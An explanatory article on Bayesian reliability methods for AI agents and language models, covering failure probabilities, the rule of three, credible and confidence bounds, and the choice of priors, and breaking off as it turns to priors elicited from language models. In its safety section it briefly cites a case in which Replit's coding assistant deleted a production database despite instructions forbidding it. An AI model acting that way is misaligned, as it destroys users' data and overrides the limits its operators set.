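# Bayesian Reliability Methods for Evaluating AI Systems and What They Can Establish from Limited Test Data

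## Failure probability, test runs and bounds

Bayesian reliability assessment is a set of statistical methods for judging how often a system will fail, based on a limited number of tests and an explicit statement of what the assessor believed before running them. Engineers developed much of it for software in nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft, where failures can be catastrophic and engineers need evidence before the system goes into service. Researchers have since applied the methods to self-driving cars, language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) and AI agents (language models that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and changing files or records).

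Suppose a company tests an agent on 3,000 tasks and the agent completes every one. Dividing failures by runs gives an estimated failure probability of zero. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, calls such an estimate dangerously optimistic, because imperfect software can easily pass a whole test campaign by luck. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.7% chance. A perfect test result is therefore only weak evidence of which agent the company has, even though over the next million runs the first would fail about 100 times on average and the second about once.

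### Runs, failures and reliability

A run is one trial of the system on one task, with a defined start and end, scored as a success or a failure. For a program that sorts emails, one prompt and one reply are enough. A run is harder to define for a customer-support system. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses one billing dispute as the unit, which begins with a new request and ends with an answer, a handover to a human, abandonment, or a turn limit. Evaluators have to decide in advance how to score each ending.

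A failure is a departure from what the specification requires, so changing the specification changes the failure probability even if the system stays the same. Zhao cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but also avoided fewer questions and produced more plausible wrong answers. Whether the adaptation made them fail less depends partly on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. The grader, which software engineers call an "oracle", is the person, program or model that decides whether each run is a failure.

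The failure probability, p, is the chance that a run drawn from a stated pattern of use ends in a stated kind of failure. It suits systems that act when called upon. For a system that operates continuously, a failure rate per hour is often more natural, but the choice takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, use a probability per demand for a reactor's emergency shut-down system and a rate for a system that actively controls a dangerous process. For flight control, they suggest measuring failure per flight, because the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing, which an hourly average would hide.

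Reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take this definition from the American National Standards Institute and replace the period with a number of future tasks. If every run has the same failure probability p and the runs are independent, the reliability over m runs is

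R(m) = (1 − p)^m.

If each run fails independently with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the probability of no failures is about 90% over 1,000 runs, 37% over 10,000, and practically zero over a million. Calling a system "reliable" therefore means little without stating the number of runs.

Work on agents also uses "reliability" more loosely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with twelve metrics in total. One metric measures whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets the highest score. This metric is useful, but it does not measure the probability of failure-free operation.

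### Accuracy, safety and security

Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of tasks. Developers often choose those tasks because they are hard or because they separate one model from another, so the tasks may not resemble actual use. An accuracy score alone also doesn't describe how the system will perform in future runs. Zhao accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability claim, provided someone justifies the link between its tasks and actual use, defines failure, and quantifies the uncertainty.

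Safety concerns harm, which a high success rate doesn't rule out. An agent that maintains a company's databases could complete 99,999 of every 100,000 tasks and irrecoverably wipe the customer records in the remaining one. It would be reliable by most commercial standards, but unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent that prepares payments could give up on a third of its tasks and still be safe, despite being unreliable, if it handed every doubtful case to a clerk before any money moved.

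Strigini and Littlewood treat safety as reliability with respect to a narrower class of failures. Most of the statistics still applies if p is the probability of a dangerous failure alone, but determining which failures are dangerous, and to whom, requires a separate analysis. Security needs a different kind of argument because an attacker chooses inputs in response to the defences, so the frequency of those inputs in ordinary use does not indicate the risk.

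### The operational profile

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the tasks and inputs a system meets in actual use. It enters the failure probability directly. If π(x) is the share of task x in use, and q(x) is the chance that the system fails on x, then

p = Σ π(x) q(x),

summed over all tasks. For a conventional program with a fixed input and internal state, q(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model usually samples its reply at random, so q(x) can lie anywhere between.

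Two people who use the same model can therefore face quite different failure probabilities. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another in the evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. A hypothetical user with nine in ten questions like the easier set and the rest like the harder one would see a failure probability of about 13%. A user with the reverse mix would see about 41%.

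For the same reason, a count of known defects is a poor measure of reliability. In a study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

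Obtaining a profile is laborious. John Musa, who worked on telephone software at AT&T, estimated that it takes between one person-week and one person-year of effort per project in most cases, according to Strigini and Littlewood. For agents, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes dividing tasks into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group's share from a usage log, with an allowance for the log's limited length. Broad groups can still hide large variations in performance. Sclar and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could shift the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. A profile that records topics but not how people phrase and format their requests may miss variation of that size.

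### Chance and ignorance

Even a perfect profile leaves two kinds of uncertainty about the agent. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, since nobody knows which task will arrive next or which reply the model will sample. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of p itself, since nobody knows which tasks the agent would fail on.

More testing reduces ignorance about p but does not reduce the chance variation between runs. If the company knew that p was exactly 1 in 10,000, it still could not say whether run 3,001 would fail. It could predict about 100 failures in the next million runs, give or take 20 or so, because chance variation largely averages out over many runs. Ignorance about p does not average out, because the same unknown p applies to every run. If p is really 1 in 1,000, the company should expect 1,000 failures in those million runs.

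### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference represents uncertainty about p as a probability distribution. For example, a box holds fair coins and bent coins that land heads 20% of the time, and 90% of the coins are fair. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets three heads. The prior is the state of belief before the flips, which is 90% fair and 10% bent. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each possibility, which is 11.7% for a fair coin and 20.1% for a bent one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, which is 84% fair and 16% bent. If half the coins had been bent, the same ten flips would have left a 63% probability of a bent coin.

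We can apply the same steps to the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that the company considers only three values of p and gives them equal prior probability.

| Failure probability p | Prior | Chance of 3,000 runs without failure | Posterior | Expected failures in the next million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33.3% | 74.1% | 41.4% | 100 |
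| 1 in 1,000,000 | 33.3% | 99.7% | 55.8% | 1 |

The test has nearly ruled out the worst value of p and barely changed the relative probabilities of the other two. Averaging over the posterior gives a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that run 3,001 fails, and about 20% that the next million runs all succeed. Almost all of that 20% comes from the possibility that p is 1 in a million, which the company included in the prior and the test could do little to confirm. Assessors normally spread the prior over a continuous range of values, but the arithmetic has the same form.

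### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

Assessors usually want an upper limit on p, and two kinds are easy to confuse. A 95% credible bound is a value b for which the posterior probability that p lies below b is 95%, given the prior, the model and the observed data. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that, if the entire test were repeated many times, would give a bound at or above p in at least 95% of the repetitions, whatever the true value of p. This 95% describes the procedure, because p is treated as a fixed number with no probability attached.

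For the agent, the 95% confidence bound is about 1 in 1,000, because an agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a record with no failures. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that p is below 1 in 1,000. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy". It takes a probability that holds before the data are collected and applies it to the particular interval calculated from them. The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

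A credible bound gives the probability that p is below a given limit, which is what most people want to know, but it requires a prior. Under the three-value prior in the table, p is at most 1 in 10,000 with 97% probability. This limit is one-tenth of the confidence bound from the same 3,000 runs because the prior excludes every value between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A prior that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible gives a 95% credible bound of about 1 in 1,000, which is almost the same number as the confidence bound but has a different meaning.

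Strigini and Littlewood prefer the Bayesian approach, and they argue for it using two imaginary components that must meet the same target. One is small, thoroughly inspected and written by a competent team. The other is large and comes from a company notorious for poor quality. At a fixed confidence level, both must pass the same number of tests, which seems wrong, and a prior is the natural way to account for the difference. Strigini and Littlewood concede that customer and supplier may have to negotiate the prior, and they accept confidence levels as a legitimate way to agree on an acceptance test, as long as nobody interprets them as probabilities.

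Credible bounds need not be right as often as their stated probability. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) points out that, over many repeated datasets, 68.3% credible intervals will not in general contain the true value 68.3% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested coverage by simulating 80,000 small test sets of 3 to 100 questions. Intervals from the usual normal approximation fell well short of their stated coverage in many of these settings, while Bayesian credible intervals and Wilson confidence intervals came close to theirs. However, the simulation drew the true success rates from a specified prior, and credible intervals that use the matching prior have the right coverage on average by construction. This guarantee does not extend to an assessor whose prior is badly wrong.

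### The assumptions of the simplest model

Both kinds of bound, in their simplest form, rest on the same four assumptions.

1. The system is fixed. The model, its instructions, its sampling settings and its tools stay the same throughout the test and throughout the later use that the claim covers.
2. The runs are independent. Given p, the outcome of one run does not alter the chance of failure on another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones, for this reason.
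3. The test tasks are random draws from the operational profile, so that each kind of task turns up with the frequency it has in use.
4. The grader detects every failure, and does not mark successes as failures.

When all four assumptions hold, each run fails independently with the same probability p, and the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution. A reactor's protection system can come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, because demands on it are rare and far apart, and engineers understand the plant well enough to simulate them. An agent is further from meeting them. Zhao notes that an agent's earlier actions can change the conditions it meets later, and that its tools and outside services can change while the underlying model stays the same. The company with 3,000 clean runs has to argue for each assumption separately, because it would have recorded the same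 count if the grader had missed a dozen failures.

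## What a test with few or no failures shows

If all four assumptions hold, we can use the company's 3,000 clean runs to calculate an upper limit on the agent's failure probability with one line of algebra. With a little more algebra, we can calculate the chance that the next thousand or million runs will also be clean, and that result is much less reassuring.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

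An agent with failure probability p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value b at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − b)^n = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 3,000 runs, b is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,002, the confidence bound that section one rounded to 1 in 1,000.

This is the zero-failure case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) points out that the name can mislead, because the coverage is at least the stated 95%, not precisely 95%. Some regulators insist on exact intervals, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), which also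 calculates how much wider the intervals and larger the samples must be to guarantee that coverage.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so b is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which needs no calculator and gives 0.1% for the agent. Both approximations overestimate the bound, so 3/n is always above the exact value, but the gap matters only in short tests. After seven clean runs the rule gives 43% and the exact formula 35%, which is why *evalpower*, a software library for analysing repeated agent runs, uses the exact formula. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, when reports of keyhole operations with no deaths were becoming common.

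The rule's best-known example is also medical. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, take it from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye had caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve times the risk of the old dye. If the new dye were as dangerous as the old one, the probability of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would still have been 78%.

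Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs that a given bound requires.

| Upper bound on p | Rule of three (95%) | Exact (95%) | Exact (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The company did five more runs than it needed for a bound of 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many runs, which soon becomes impractical.

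Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-team suites, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of producing none. Kaur wants laboratories to publish the bound as well as reporting that they saw no harmful outputs. Outsiders can seldom calculate it themselves. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

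Comparing published bounds also requires checking whether they are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so with no failures its upper end is a 97.5% bound. For 16 runs without a failure, *evalpower* reports 17.1% as the one-sided bound and 20.6% as the top of the two-sided interval. The corresponding figures for the agent are 0.100% and 0.123%.

### The same bound from a uniform prior

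The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, and the simplest choice treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Multiplying this flat density by the likelihood, (1 − p)^n, and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior density

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n.

Statisticians call this a Beta(1, n + 1) distribution. The posterior probability that p lies below b is 1 − (1 − b)^(n + 1), and setting it to 95% gives

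b = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)).

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for n + 1 clean runs. The uniform prior therefore has the same effect as one more clean run, which lowers the agent's bound by a negligible amount, from 0.09981% to 0.09977%.

The extra success arises because the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is itself a credible bound, under a prior with density proportional to 1/(1 − p). This prior puts so much weight near p = 1, where the agent always fails, that its integral is infinite. The classical bound therefore corresponds to a more pessimistic starting point than the uniform distribution, but updating its prior on a single success gives the uniform distribution.

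In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that among the common priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner reproduce the rule of three.

For the agent, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2), or 0.033%, and the median is 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300. Both are well below the 95% bound of 1 in 1,000. A company budgeting for compensation payments should use the mean, which gives an expected 333 failures in a million runs. Using the bound would triple that estimate.

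Overstating a probability isn't always cautious, either. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. A false-positive rate of zero would have meant that she certainly had the disorder, while using the rule-of-three bound as the rate put the chance under 2%. They consulted medical experts, chose a prior, and used the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, which put the chance at about 5%. The supposedly conservative bound had therefore understated the chance of a serious illness by a factor of almost three.

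### One or two failures

With x failures in n runs, the posterior under a uniform prior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). Its 95th percentile again equals the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound for a test with one more success, that is, x failures in n + 1 runs. If one of the company's 3,000 runs had failed, the bound would be about 0.16%. With two failures it would be about 0.21%, about three times the observed failure rate of 0.067%.

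When failures are rare, a single failure can be much stronger evidence than a clean test. A clean test of 3,000 runs hardly distinguishes an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs from one that fails once in a million, but exactly one failure in 3,000 runs is 74 times as probable for the worse agent. At higher rates, a clean test can be the stronger evidence, as Kaur finds when comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts. A single harmful output in that test favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

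After a failure, the company might extend the test. A bound of 0.1% with one failure takes about 4,740 runs in total, so it would need about 1,740 more runs with no further failures. The 95% guarantee holds if the company planned 4,740 runs from the start, but not if it decides to extend the test after seeing the failure. An agent whose failure probability is exactly 0.1% should pass no more than 5% of the time. With the unplanned extension, it passes 7.6% of the time, because it has a 5.0% chance of completing the first 3,000 runs without a failure and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those runs and then completing the extension without another failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same warning about an audit of 2,995 human-written documents for false alarms by an AI-text detector. Evaluators who want to stop or continue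 according to the results can use confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid whenever the test ends. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) recommends them for this purpose.

The posterior depends only on the prior and the observed results, so it stays the same however the company reached its total. This is convenient for a company that can't fix its testing budget in advance, but it does not restore the guarantee about how often bad agents pass.

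### From a bound to the next runs

Customers care about what will happen when they use the agent. If p were known, the chance of m more runs without a failure would be (1 − p)^m. Since it isn't, the assessor averages that chance over the posterior:

∫ (1 − p)^m (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For a single further run the chance of success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance of failure is 1/(n + 2), the posterior mean. With x earlier failures, the chance of another on the next run is (x + 1)/(n + 2).

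This is the rule of succession, which Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. From five thousand years of recorded mornings, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Critics ridiculed the calculation, but Laplace had added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. The rule uses only the count and a flat prior, so an engineer who knows how the agent works may have good reason to depart from it.

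For the agent after 3,000 clean runs, the formula gives the following.

| Further runs | Chance of no failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 333 |

A test with no failures gives only an even chance that an equally long period of use will also have none. For a 95% chance, the test has to be about 19 times as long as the period of use, so covering the next 3,000 runs would take about 57,000 test runs without a failure.

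The 0.3% in the last row is consistent with a bound of 0.1% on p because the bound applies to a single run, while the last row covers a million. A customer who uses the agent for 100 runs has a 97% chance of never seeing a failure, but if the company has 10,000 such customers, at least one failure is almost certain. For even a 50% chance of a clean million, p would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 million. The test is strong evidence against values above 1 in 1,000, but the posterior probability that p is below 1 in 1.4 million is only 0.2%. With the three-value prior in section one, the same test led to a 20% chance of a clean million, because that prior assigned a one-third probability to an agent that fails once in a million runs.

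Using a single estimate of p instead of the whole posterior gives the wrong prediction. If p were equal to the posterior mean, the chance of another 3,000 clean runs would be 37%. The correct figure is 50%, because the posterior includes many values of p well below the mean, and these account for most of the probability of a long stretch without failures.

Tuyl and colleagues explain that the three in the rule of three is a limit on the expected number of failures, and that the actual number also varies by chance. Some writers have wrongly taken the rule to mean that a second test of the same size will produce at most three failures. In the agent's next 3,000 runs, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three failures are very nearly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which leaves about a 6% chance of more than three. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" as a 95% limit on the actual number.

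### Where the normal approximation breaks down

Most error bars on language-model benchmarks come from a different method, which Miller (2024) proposed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* when published scores usually had no error bars. It treats the questions as a random sample from a larger imaginary pool and relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. If the observed success rate on n questions is s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. Miller also suggested that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an illustrative calculation in which an evaluator needs 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models.

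With no failures, s is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the company had proved that its agent never fails. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed results, has the same problem, because every sample drawn from 3,000 successes contains only successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, shows intervals collapsing this way in two real benchmarks, one with 20 tool-use tasks and one with 15 competition mathematics problems. Some of the paper's other intervals extend past 100%. If the agent fails one, two or three times in 3,000 runs, its interval also includes impossible values, because the lower end for the failure probability is negative.

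The normal approximation is also inaccurate in less extreme cases, as the 80,000 simulated test sets from section one show. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often with smaller test sets. The Bayesian intervals, which used a uniform prior, and the Wilson intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider and contained it more often than necessary.

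The Wilson method also uses a bell curve, but it calculates the spread from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate, so the interval keeps a sensible width when there are no failures. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, though it fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations. Later work on evaluation has mostly taken a similar approach. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adopts the uniform prior and proves that this prior ranks models in the same order as their raw average scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

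These results don't show which method suits an agent that almost never fails. When true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about one in 100 simulated models fails less than 1% of the time, so good average coverage is weak evidence of good coverage at failure rates near 0.1%. For the company's test, a one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.090%, below the exact bound of 0.0998%. An agent with a failure probability just above 0.090% would have a 6.7% chance of passing the test with no failures, more than the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. For a failure-free test, the exact bound or the nearly identical Bayesian bound from a uniform prior is safer, and both take one line to calculate.

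The normal approximation is adequate when a test has many successes and many failures. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but decline to name a minimum size, because it depends on the context. When failures are rare, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation is adequate than the number of runs. If the agent failed 30 of its 3,000 runs, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval would be 1.36% by the normal approximation and 1.42% by the exact method, which is close enough for most purposes. If it failed once, the limits would be 0.10% and 0.19%, so the approximation would give little more than half the exact value.

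## Choosing a prior and how much it decides

The 0.1% credible bound on the agent's failure probability came from a uniform prior. With other common priors, the same 3,000 failure-free runs give bounds as low as 0.015%, and predictions for the next million runs differ far more than the bounds do.

### The Beta prior as imaginary runs

Assessors usually choose a Beta prior, which has density proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1). The uniform prior is the case a = b = 1. After x failures in n runs, the posterior is another Beta distribution:

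Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

Each failure adds one to a and each success adds one to b, so Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b runs. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, write the posterior mean as a weighted average. If n₀ = a + b is the number of imaginary runs and m₀ = a/(a + b) is the prior mean, the posterior mean is

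[n₀/(n₀ + n)] × m₀ + [n/(n₀ + n)] × (x/n).

Suppose the company believes before the test that its agent fails about once in 10,000 runs, and expresses this as Beta(1, 9999). After 3,000 clean runs, the posterior mean is 1 in 13,000 and the 95% bound is 0.023%, less than a quarter of the bound from the uniform prior. When a = 1, the bound is the same as the classical one for n + b clean runs. Here that is 12,999 runs, of which 9,999 come from the prior, not the test. The company's bound was already 0.030% before the test, so the test contributed little.

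### Why no prior expresses plain ignorance

A uniform prior on an agent's failure rate builds in an assumption about reliability, even though it looks like a neutral choice for an assessor with no earlier evidence. It gives a 50% probability that the agent fails more than half its tasks and only a 0.1% probability that it fails less than once in 1,000.

A prior can be flat on one scale and steep on another. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, then u = log₁₀ p has a density proportional to 10^u, which rises tenfold with each power of ten. The uniform prior puts 90% of its probability between 0.1 and 1, and 0.09% between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For an engineer who thinks in powers of ten, this amounts to a strong belief that the agent is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a general version of this argument, due to Chandler. Someone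 with no opinion about a quantity X should have no opinion about 1/X either, but a uniform distribution for X is not uniform for 1/X. For the agent, 1/p is the average number of runs per failure, and the uniform prior gives an even chance that this number is below two.

*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that the other standard priors are also flat on some scale. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is flat in arcsin(2p − 1), and Haldane's, Beta(0, 0), is flat in the logarithm of the odds. Harold Jeffreys derived his prior from a rule that gives consistent answers whichever scale the assessor uses. However, the rule depends on the test design, so a company that planned to test until the first failure would get a different prior from one that planned 3,000 runs of the same agent.

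For rare failures, a natural alternative is a log-uniform prior, which has density proportional to 1/p and so gives every tenfold range of p equal weight. Its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite, and observing n tests without a failure does not fix this, because the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)^n/p, whose integral is also infinite. The posterior is therefore improper and gives no bound on p. If the assessor sets a lower limit on p, the posterior gives a bound, but the bound depends on that limit.

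For the agent's 3,000 clean runs, the priors give these results.

| Prior | 95% bound on p | Expected failures in the next million runs | Chance that the next million all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.100% | 333 | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.064% | 167 | 5.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.019% | 33 | 56% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at 10⁻⁶ | 0.030% | 63 | 4% |
| Log-uniform, cut off at 10⁻⁹ | 0.015% | 27 | 52% |
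| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.023% | 77 | 1.3% |

Moving the log-uniform cut-off from one in a million to one in a billion halves the bound, and moving it to one in a trillion lowers the bound to 0.009%. No test of 3,000 runs could help the assessor choose between these cut-offs. The cut-off has an even larger effect on long-run predictions. Moving it from one in a million to one in a billion changes the chance of a million runs without a failure from very unlikely to slightly more likely than not.

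Beta(0.1, 0.1) represents only a fifth of an imaginary run and treats success and failure symmetrically, yet it gives a tighter bound than Beta(1, 9999), which represents 10,000 imaginary runs. Most of its probability lies close to 0 or 1, and a test with no failures eliminates the part near 1, leaving most of the probability near 0. Winkler and colleagues found that, across the family Beta(a, a), the bound similarly falls towards zero as a shrinks. They conclude that none of these priors is really noninformative when there have been no failures.

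A single failure removes most of the difference between the bounds that the priors give. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the bound would be 0.16% with the uniform prior, 0.13% with Jeffreys' and 0.10% with the log-uniform prior at either cut-off. The choice of default prior matters most when the test finds no failures, which is the result companies most want to report.

All the priors so far give zero probability to an agent that never fails, and that probability stays at zero after any number of clean runs. Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts a lump of probability on perfection. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes it as a reaction to the uniform prior. In the version given by *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), half the prior probability is on perfection and the rest is uniform. The probability of perfection after n clean runs is then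 (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.97% for the agent.

That figure depends heavily on the uniform half of the prior, under which an imperfect agent would almost certainly fail during the test. If the company replaces that half with Beta(1, 9999), the same 3,000 runs raise the probability of perfection from 50% to only 57%.

### Sources of an informative prior

Since every prior reflects some opinion, an assessor may as well use one based on evidence. That evidence is nearly always about something other than the system under test, so the assessor has to argue that the two are similar enough for it to apply.

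An earlier version of the same agent is the closest source of evidence for a prior. If that version completed 9,998 runs without a failure, updating a uniform prior on those runs gives Beta(1, 9999). Using this as the new version's prior counts each old run as a run of the new version, which assumes that both have the same failure probability. The assessor could count every ten old runs as one, which raises the bound to 0.075%, but would then have to justify that discount. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that reusing the old system's distribution can be too optimistic even when the new system is certainly no worse.

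A prior can also draw on data from other systems of the same kind. Littlewood and colleagues describe two-stage models, used in the nuclear industry, that treat each system's failure rate as a draw from a shared distribution and estimate that distribution from past failures. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares several ways of fitting a Beta prior to records of components that failed when called upon. These methods assume the new system is a typical member of the group. That assumption is reasonable for nominally identical pumps in identical conditions but hard to justify for software, because two control systems from one manufacturer may do different work in different industries. For agents, the company would have to say which agents count as similar and whether they handled the same tasks with the same tools.

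The radiology dye example from section two shows how much such a prior can add without anyone noticing. Winkler and colleagues suppose that an assessor expects the new dye to have about the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. They fit Beta(0.042, 27.96) to these two judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Although the prior represents only 28 imaginary patients, the shape of the fitted curve is largely responsible for the low bound. The curve gives a probability of about two-thirds that the dye's risk is below one in a million, which does not follow from either judgement.

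A prior can be built from tests of the system's components. The company might know that its agent makes a serious mistake in 1 of 100 runs, and that a separate checking program misses 1 in 100 mistakes. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000, the mean of the Beta(1, 9999) prior. This calculation assumes that the parts behave in the full system as they did alone, and that the agent's mistakes in use are no harder to catch than those in the checker's own test. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, explain why engineers cannot assume this for two safety channels that back each other up. An input that makes one channel fail is likely to be difficult, and so more likely to make the other fail too. If the checker missed half of the agent's real mistakes because both programs tended to fail on the same tasks,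 the failure probability would be 1 in 200.

Expert judgement can draw on all these sources, as well as on facts that never appear in a failure record, such as the quality of the development team. The expert needs relevant experience and must be able to express it as a distribution, which Zhao and colleagues doubt assessors can do. In some medical applications, extensive earlier data can guide the prior, but for safety-critical software such data are often scarce or missing. Working backwards from the claim can make the expert's task easier. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces the task to judging whether certain borderline priors are plausible. Similarly, the company can calculate what prior it would need in order to claim with 95% probability that p is below 1 in 10,000. With a = 1, b would have to be about 26,960, so nine-tenths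 of the runs behind the claim would come from the prior rather than from testing. An expert who cannot specify a whole distribution may still be able to say whether that prior is credible.

### Asking a language model for the prior

Some statisticians now ask language models these questions. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, audited the practice for regression, where the prior describes how strongly each feature is believed to affect an outcome such as a house price. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the feature names and asked for a best guess and a range of uncertainty for each effect.

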